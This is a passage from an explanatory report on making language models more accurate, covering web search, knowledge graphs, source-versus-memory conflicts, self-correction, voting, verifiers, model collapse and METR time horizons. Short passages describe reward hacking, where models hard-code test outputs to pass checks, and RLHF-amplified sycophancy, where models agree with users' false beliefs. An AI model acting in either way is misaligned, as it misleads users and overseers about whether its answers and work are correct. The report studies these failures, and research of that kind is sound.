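| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Its rate rose slightly in programming, as GPT-5.2's did on legal cases, though both increases are small enough to be chance. Still, a firm that bought search for its legal team because GPT-5.2 improved on average would not have seen that improvement in its legal work.

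The hallucination rates without search are higher than they would be if the test checked only whether claims were true. A model answering from memory has to recall both the fact and a document that states it, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Search solves part of this problem by giving the model documents to cite.

With search, both models gave far fewer wrong references, but their sources still didn't support many of their claims. On research questions, Opus 4.5's wrong references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

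Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.2 chose the more authoritative sources but wrote about parts of them it had not read.

Errors of this kind are hard for a reader to spot. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and was cited correctly, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error. Even people who read the sources don't always agree. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from research answers and agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about whether the source supported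 the claim. The automatic judge agreed with them on 87.9%.

In a long conversation, a model's own mistake can also become a source, because at each turn the model receives everything said so far, including any false references it has given. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the error rate fell as the conversation went on, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

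Oumi, an AI company, found a similar gap between answers and citations in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Between two rounds of its test, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google has objected to the test. An unsupported answer can still be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the links.

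### Missing facts and mistaken questions

A passage can be relevant to a question and still not answer it. If someone asks about a ferry's suitcase allowance, the company's page might list the charges for bicycles, dogs and trailers but never mention suitcases. Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient context if it contains enough information to answer the question. Search software ranks by relevance, so it can rank an insufficient passage first. The model should then say that the page doesn't give the allowance, or search again. But a page on the right subject can make a guess look better supported than it is.

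News is a demanding test of retrieval, because a model can't have learned the day's events in training. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on news every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they based their questions on BBC reports in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The models all had web search and included Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The researchers found that models could struggle to retrieve correct information.

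The summary describes three ways this can go wrong. The search may return a document that lacks the necessary fact, the model may have had too little training in the document's language to extract the fact, or the question may contain an error, such as a wrong name.

Sources can't supply the right answer to a question with a false premise, because it has none. If someone asks why Minister Smith resigned yesterday when Minister Jones did, a search for Smith may return Smith's old speeches and a dispute about Smith's budget. A less careful model would give the budget dispute as the reason. A helpful one would notice that none of the pages reports a resignation, search for one, and correct the user.

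Models are better at noticing when the whole subject is invented. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that invented titles don't appear in the training text, while obscure ones appear just enough to encourage a guess. A question with a single wrong name probably resembles the obscure case, since everything else in it matches real events.

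### Facts the model already has

Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that three general-purpose models did better on medical tests than two specialised clinical tools that look things up in medical sources. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) then tested whether a more structured source would do better. Both work for the company that makes the graph software they tested, though their main result goes against the company's interest.

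A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a drug linked to the disease it treats. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. For each question, GPT-4.1 identified the relevant names, wrote a query and ran it, correcting the query up to twice if it failed. The model under test then received the results and answered the question. The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

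A repeat of the test used a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, which could not have been in any model's training data. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Accuracy (%) | Exam, model alone | Exam, with graph | Invented facts, model alone | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
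| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

On the exam, the graph made no significant difference to any model. On the invented facts, it raised every model from guessing to nearly perfect accuracy. The gain was as large for the strongest model as for the weakest, which supports the view that better models still need sources for new facts. A mixed test, with 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in the same graph, gave the same pattern. The models already knew all the textbook facts, so the graph could not improve accuracy on those, but it raised accuracy on the invented ones to 100%.

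A simple program with no language model also got every question right in the mixed test, by looking up the answer and matching it to an option. The results with the invented facts therefore show how much a source helps when it certainly contains the answer and one query can find it. A hospital's records would be messier. In another test, the models did just as well when they received the invented facts as ordinary text instead of a graph. Storing the facts in a graph mainly saved money, because the language model had to extract each fact only once and later questions could reuse it.

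Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that sources help only when the deciding fact is neither in the training data nor something the model can work out. They added the second condition after testing models on 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026. Most of the models predated the approvals, yet they chose the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time, because drug names contain clues. The ending "-penem", for example, indicates a type of antibiotic. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't indicate its use. The models picked it in only one of 12 attempts, while the graph supplied it every time.

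That conclusion is probably too strong, even with the added condition. GPT-4.1 nano got 29% of the exam questions wrong on its own, so it plainly did not know everything it needed, and the graph still didn't help. Perhaps the graph lacked the relevant facts, or the model reasoned badly about the patients. In either case, the facts were not redundant. The margins of error were also between 4 and 7 points, wide enough to hide a modest benefit. (An early trial with eight questions had seemed to show a striking pattern, with the graph helping weak models and harming strong ones. It disappeared when the researchers tested 200.)

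A model can't always produce a fact that was in its training data, as WikiProfile showed for Wikipedia. Every answer in the closed-book part of FACTS appears in Wikipedia, yet GPT-5 missed 44% of them. The large gain from search on SimpleQA also came on stable facts available on the web, many of which the model had probably seen in training. As a rule, a source helps when it supplies something the model can't reliably produce by itself, whether or not the training data contained it.

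### When the source and the model disagree

Supplying the right document does no good if the model trusts its memory instead. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested which one wins and whether training can change that. They worked with small open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. First, they asked questions without sources and kept the facts that the model knew, 1,089 of them for the smallest model. They then asked again, this time with a passage that stated something different, and calculated

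update rate = answers from the passage / (answers from the passage + answers from memory)

A rate of 100% means that whenever the model gives either the passage's answer or the one from its memory, it gives the passage's. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, started at 55.8%, little better than choosing between the two at random.

Gupta and Gupta trained copies of this model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the model generated several answers to each question and the software rewarded the better ones. In supervised training, it imitated example answers, many of which followed a passage that contradicted common knowledge. In preference training, it saw pairs of answers and learned to favour the one that followed the passage.

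| Training | Update rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9 |
| Supervised training with conflicting passages | 62.0 |
| Preference training | 64.6 |

Preference training worked much better on a second test that resembled its training examples, where it raised the same model's rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. Four other models, from three families, also ended between 94% and 98%. The smaller gain on the first test suggests that much of the effect depends on questions resembling those used in training, so a company would want to test the method on its own documents before relying on it.

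Reinforcement learning did improve the skill it rewarded, raising the model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions answered from supplied passages, from 0.44 to 0.56. However, the model did not become much more likely to follow a document that contradicted its memory, probably because ordinary questions seldom create such a conflict. Even a version rewarded for following conflicting passages improved by less than one point. Gupta and Gupta considered whether it improved so little because it rarely gave the passage's answer and so rarely earned the reward. But when they first taught it to give that answer more often, reinforcement learning still added almost nothing. Other researchers have improved the use of sources with rewards designed for that purpose, so the result applies to these methods and not to reinforcement learning in general.

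The audit also looked inside the models to see what had changed. Before any training, Gupta and Gupta took the model's average activations when it followed a passage and subtracted the average when it followed its memory:

d = mean(activations | follows passage) − mean(activations | follows memory)

They then added d to the untrained model's activations while it answered. The model followed the passage on 56.9% of the facts it knew, compared with 46.0% when they added a random vector of the same size. When they subtracted d from the preference-trained model's activations, it followed the passage 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a random vector, but it also more often gave neither answer. The same few components of the model mattered most before and after training. So the model could already rely on a source, and training mainly made it do so more often. For models of this size at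 least, developers may not need to build a new ability to use sources.

However, the passages in these tests were deliberately false, so a model that scored 100% would have repeated every falsehood it was given. A firm whose price list is newer than the model's training text wants the model to always follow the list. But when a source conflicts with the model's memory, a model that always follows the source is right only as often as the source is, which might be 95% of the time for the price list and 40% for a random web page. Training a model to defer to sources therefore improves accuracy only where someone keeps the sources correct. It can also have side effects, as when preference training lowered the HotpotQA score of a Llama model by almost 10 points, though it barely changed the score of the smallest Qwen model.

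### Models built to look facts up

A more radical approach is to stop the model from memorising facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using small models trained on Wikipedia. Another language model first marked the facts in the text as database entries. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it inserted a lookup for "Napoleon, birth date" and the database's reply, 15 August 1769, just before the date itself. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

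Ordinary pretraining would penalise the model for failing to predict the date in that reply. Zhao and colleagues removed this penalty by changing the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in the database's reply and 1 for nearly all others. The model still has to learn when to look something up and what query to write, but training doesn't reward it for memorising the reply. When it answers a user, it writes the same kind of lookup, the software fetches the value, and the model continues its answer.

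The table compares a model built this way with an ordinary model of the same size and with Meta's Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The first column gives the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported. The other columns give accuracy on two sets of short factual tasks, one focused on rare subjects.

| Model | Biographies (%) | Rare subjects (%) | Completing Wikipedia facts (%) |
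|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 22.7 | 52.0 |
| Limited-memory, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 29.2 | 60.5 |

Looking up facts compensated for most of the difference in size, and did much more than that on rare subjects. Zhao and colleagues also found that the limited-memory models predicted ordinary text better than their counterparts and did about as well on general tests of language understanding. They argue that looking up a fact is easier to learn than memorising it.

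Ordinary retrieval was still better for some tasks. A standard model given four Wikipedia articles with each question completed 75.8% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 58.7% for the limited-memory model of similar size. Those questions use Wikipedia's own wording, which makes the right article easy to find. The limited-memory model did better on rare subjects, by 52.0% to 37.5%, and slightly better on biographies. The two methods could also be combined, with retrieval supplying background and the database supplying exact values.

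The model is designed to depend more on its source. With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter model's score on Wikipedia facts fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, well below the ordinary model's 52.0%. The score stayed above zero, so the model had clearly still memorised some facts. In return, whoever runs the database can correct a fact by editing one entry, or make the model forget it by deleting the entry. Software can also detect when a lookup fails because a fact is missing, whereas a standard model with retrieval may fall back on its memory without any sign of this.

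The experiments don't show that this would work for a large commercial model. They cover only facts made up of a thing, a property and a value, such as a person's date of birth. Explanations and legal arguments are harder to put into that form. The database can contain errors, and a lookup sometimes matches the wrong entry. Even with the database, about two-thirds of the claims in the small model's biographies were unsupported.

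## Whether models can correct their own errors

In intrinsic self-correction, a model rereads its own answer and tries to fix any errors without a source, a tool or a reviewer. If this worked reliably, models could replace much of their outside help with some extra computing. But it can only work if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and how well models do that depends heavily on the task.

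### Asking a model to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case against self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its answer in writing, and then answer again with the review in its input, for up to two rounds. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested it with and without the key.

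| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Using the answer key to choose which answers to revise makes the models look better at correcting themselves than they were. Only wrong answers go back for revision, so a model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. The common-sense questions have five options each, so crossing out each wrong answer and guessing at random from the rest, up to twice, would fix about half the errors. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to what it achieved with the key.

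Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Self-correction went worse on the common-sense questions because their wrong options look plausible, so asking the model to find fault with its answer could lead it to abandon the right option.

Huang and colleagues traced an earlier success of self-correction on a writing task to the wording of the instructions. The request for a revision had spelled out requirements that the original request left vague. When they put those requirements in the original request, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

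The models in these experiments are long out of date, and newer ones do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a similar chance to revise. They calculated each model's net gain, which is the number of wrong answers it corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
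|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

The logic puzzles ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding such a set can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into each condition. Revision removed about two-thirds of the five models' errors on these puzzles and made almost no right answers wrong. But checking an answer to an expert question often takes the same knowledge that the model lacked when it answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 20 in every 100 expert answers from wrong to right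 or from right to wrong, for a net gain of little more than one right answer per 100.

Stav and colleagues found the same pattern within a set of hard reasoning tasks. Language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check, and revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier (rank correlation 0.65). Revision did little for film recommendations, for example.

The study has a weakness that Huang and colleagues had criticized in earlier work. Revision takes two or three calls to the model, while the first answer takes one, and Stav and colleagues didn't test other ways of using the same number of calls. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, though this explanation is less convincing for the logic puzzles, where the models left nearly every right answer unchanged.

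Many current models do most of their revising in the reasoning they write before answering. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek described a version trained only on problems that a program could grade. The model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without having been shown examples, and its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Catching mistakes can't account for all of that gain, since longer reasoning also lets a model break a problem into smaller parts. But a model that has already checked its work has less to gain from being asked to check it again, which may be one reason revision added little to the Gemini Pro models' scores.

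"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet," the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, is no longer true of reasoning in general. Their explanation, that revision fails where a model can't judge its own answer, has held up better. The WikiProfile test also showed that longer reasoning does little for facts that a model never stored.

### Taking a vote

A developer can also run the same question several times and keep the most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority vote over nine attempts will be right about 90% of the time. Voting works even better if the wrong answers differ from one another, because they split the vote.

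Majority voting doesn't help when most of a model's attempts contain the same mistake. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On eight of them, it gives the right answer 80% of the time. The other two involve a popular misconception, and it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time. A single attempt at all ten gets 68% right on average. A majority vote over nine attempts raises this to about 79%, but adding more attempts can't raise it above 80%. On the two misconceptions, voting increases the chance of error from 80% to 98%, and the typical margin is as large as on the other eight questions.

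Language models can repeat the same mistake when asked a question again. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice, it gave the same wrong answer both times to 9% of them. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, also fail consistently on some tasks. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then has agents attempt each task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. Repeated attempts can therefore make a difference only on the remaining third.

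Having copies of a model debate each other may improve accuracy less than taking a vote among several answers. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school maths problems, using three copies of GPT-3.5 for the debate. With nine responses each, debate got 83.0% right and voting 88.2%. They concluded that debate had improved on a single answer because, like voting, it brought several answers into agreement, and they saw no sign that the copies were correcting one another.

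### Checks from outside the model

Voting among a model's answers usually misses a correct answer that the model seldom gives, but an external check can identify it. If a model writes a correct program in only 10% of its attempts, a vote is unlikely to select one. With a test that accepts all correct programs and no incorrect ones, the chance of finding a correct program in 20 independent attempts is about 88%.

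In everyday use, code tests come closest to letting a model correct its own errors. The model writes a function, the software runs it, and the model revises the function after reading an error message or a failed test. The message depends on what the program did, so it can contradict what the model expected. Reynolds uses this as an example of live correction, and points out that a model that writes a function in one go has no such chance to fix mistakes, even when the function happens to work. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so a function that sorts every list in the tests may still crash on an empty one.

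Proof checkers are stricter. In a system such as Lean, the model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The program rejects invalid proofs no matter how many the model submits, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a careless translation of a claim about differences may have a valid proof but not match the original claim.

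*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 paper by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues, describes a general scheme in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of separate verifiers checks it. For a delivery route, one verifier might check that the van never carries more than its limit and another that it reaches each shop during opening hours. The software adds any objections to the prompt and asks for a new plan, repeating this until every verifier accepts a plan or the attempts run out. An accepted plan is therefore correct by the verifiers' standards, however unreliable the model is.

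In early tests with GPT-4, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the same problems when the researchers gave the objects and actions meaningless names. The verifier worked as well as before, but the model rarely proposed a valid plan. So the scheme protects against wrong answers but doesn't guarantee that the model will find a right one. It also needs someone to give the verifiers accurate information about the world. If the opening hours are out of date, a verifier can approve a plan that sends the van to a building that is closed.

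### Training on rewards that a program can check

Developers also use these checks to train models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and the training software makes the model more likely to produce the successful ones. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek used it to train R1.

Training with checkable rewards replaces one part of human feedback. In the older method, developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward, so an answer that merely sounds right can earn a high reward. Checkable rewards come from an answer key or a set of tests instead. People still choose the problems and write the keys and tests, and developers still need human ratings for qualities such as tone or usefulness, which no program can mark from a key.

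The method suits mathematics problems with a known answer, code with tests, formal proofs and logic puzzles. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new METR tests that call for this kind of judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that progress has been fastest where programs can check the work, but judgement may also be harder to learn for other reasons.

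A model can also earn the reward with a method that doesn't work in general. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so a program that only checks the answer will reward the method. The same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. In programming, a model can write a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without doing the calculation, and training then makes the model more likely to do this again. To find such cheating in its own evaluations, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

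If the program gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention on a question of fact, it rewards guessing, just like the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

### Training on a model's own output

Training with checkable rewards uses a model's own attempts, but only after a program has marked them. Training on unmarked output is riskier. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. After nine rounds, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

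When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the next model cannot learn it. Common facts last many more rounds, so a collapsing model can sound normal on familiar subjects while it loses obscure ones.

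In their 2024 reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the damage comes from discarding the old data. In their experiments, models got steadily worse when each round's output replaced the data before it. When they kept the original data and added each round's output to it, the models did not collapse.

They also worked out why in a simple statistical model, linear regression. If new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount of squared error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times what it was after one. If the data accumulates, the output of round i makes up only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total error can then never exceed

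1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error after the first round, however many rounds follow.

The reply seems right about collapse, and developers have little reason to delete their original data. But keeping that data protects only the information it contains. If a model invents a stranger's birthday and other websites copy it, no original document contradicts the invention, and the next model may see it several times and learn it as fact. Removing the error would require checking a birth record or some other outside source.

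### Whether small errors add up

Yann LeCun's argument about compounding error suggests that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each step of an answer has a chance e of containing an error, and errors are independent and can't be undone, the chance that n steps are all correct is

P(all correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable and 90% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable, so a small improvement per step can make a long task feasible. The formula behind these figures is sound, but its weak point is that it assumes no error can be undone.

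A model that notices a failed test can go back and repair the code. Let r be the share of errors that it detects and repairs, and s the share of correct steps that it spoils while checking. The error rate per step that remains is then

e′ = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s

If a model makes errors in 1% of steps, a check that corrects 90% of them and introduces none lowers the error rate to 0.1%, and the model completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. If the check also makes 0.5% of correct steps wrong, success falls to 55%. At 1%, success falls to 33%, which is worse than not checking at all. Introducing errors into correct work, the fault that Huang and colleagues found in 2023, therefore matters more as tasks get longer.

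Some evidence suggests that models have become better at correcting their own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared failed runs by older and newer agents. The newer agents were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older ones repeated actions that had already failed. The newer agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong client, also can't be undone.

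### A test on METR's time horizons

If errors compound at a steady rate, success should fall predictably as tasks get longer. METR's data can be used to test this. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model can work alone.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest rule that could explain the data. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the chance of failing is the same for every minute that a person would need. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

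S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord took the rough fit to early data as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Later measurements diverged from his prediction. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, and a METR research note (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 4.6.

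| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as first measured | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

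Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) accepts an analysis by Hamilton (2026) that fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change during a task. The best fit for AI agents had a shape value of about 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15. A shape value of 1 would mean a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a falling one. On this reading, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

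The ratio of 0.09 does count against the constant rate as a description of METR's results. It also warns users that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours may miss 80% reliability on a task of half an hour. It is weaker evidence about how models fail, partly because of the way METR fits its curves. METR assumes that

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and estimates h and the slope β separately for each model. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio depends on β alone. This curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter everywhere, which pushes the 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up.

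METR showed how strong this effect is by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Changing the results on tasks far shorter than either horizon therefore raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to over 0.2.

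The first figures for Opus 4.5 also date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. Errors in the estimated task lengths flatten the curves further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When it tried to correct for these errors, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rose to 0.17, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

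The apparent fall in the ratio from one model to the next may not be real either. METR predicted results on unseen tasks better when it gave every model the same slope, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirmed this. A shared slope makes the ratio the same for all models, about 0.19 on METR's figures. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon in that range a long way, and Opus 4.5's is 27 minutes.

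Even a perfectly measured curve would not show why models fail, because it averages over different tasks. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 20 hours. The combined 50% horizon is then about 118 minutes and the 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The failure rate seems to fall with task length only because the longer tasks that the model completes are mostly of the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when METR's curve gives a ratio of one quarter or less, failure rates within tasks could be constant, falling or rising.

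Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should match the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks of the same kind. The match should come at a shorter length if the rate rises during a task, and at a longer one if it falls. For the leading models in METR's public data, the match typically came at about 1.3 or 1.4 hours, depending on which version of the task suite Zhao used.

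That suggests that failure rates rise as a task goes on, as they would if mistakes accumulated. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. But the method assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer version of the suite, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed. The result could also mean that a task's difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each part many times.

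Newer models have made the curves harder to fit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The updated suite includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real work than on tasks that a program can score.

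The uncertainty is greatest at the high reliability that unsupervised work often requires. Under a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

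## What human steering does to accuracy, and whether less of it is needed

When no program can check a model's work, people usually have to. They can rate answers during training, write instructions, correct the model in conversation, choose among its drafts or, if they have access to its internals, change its activations. Each method can raise accuracy when the person knows something the model doesn't. But a model that follows directions well also follows mistaken ones, so more steering doesn't always reduce errors.

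### Training on what people prefer

In preference training, the second model that predicts raters' choices is called a reward model. Developers fit its score r(y) for each response y so that

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of such comparisons. Next, the training software pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to

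original probability × e^(β × r(y))

where β sets how hard the training pushes.

Early human steering made models much more truthful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the resulting models made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

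However, raters can reward accuracy only when they recognise it, and they may also reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20% of its responses and otherwise corrects the user. If agreeing responses score one point higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises false agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections score one point higher, β = 2 cuts false agreement to 3%. A model that originally agreed only once in 1,000 responses would still agree less than 1% of the time after training with β = 2, even if the scores favoured agreement. Preference training that rewards agreement therefore increases false agreement most where the original model was unsure.

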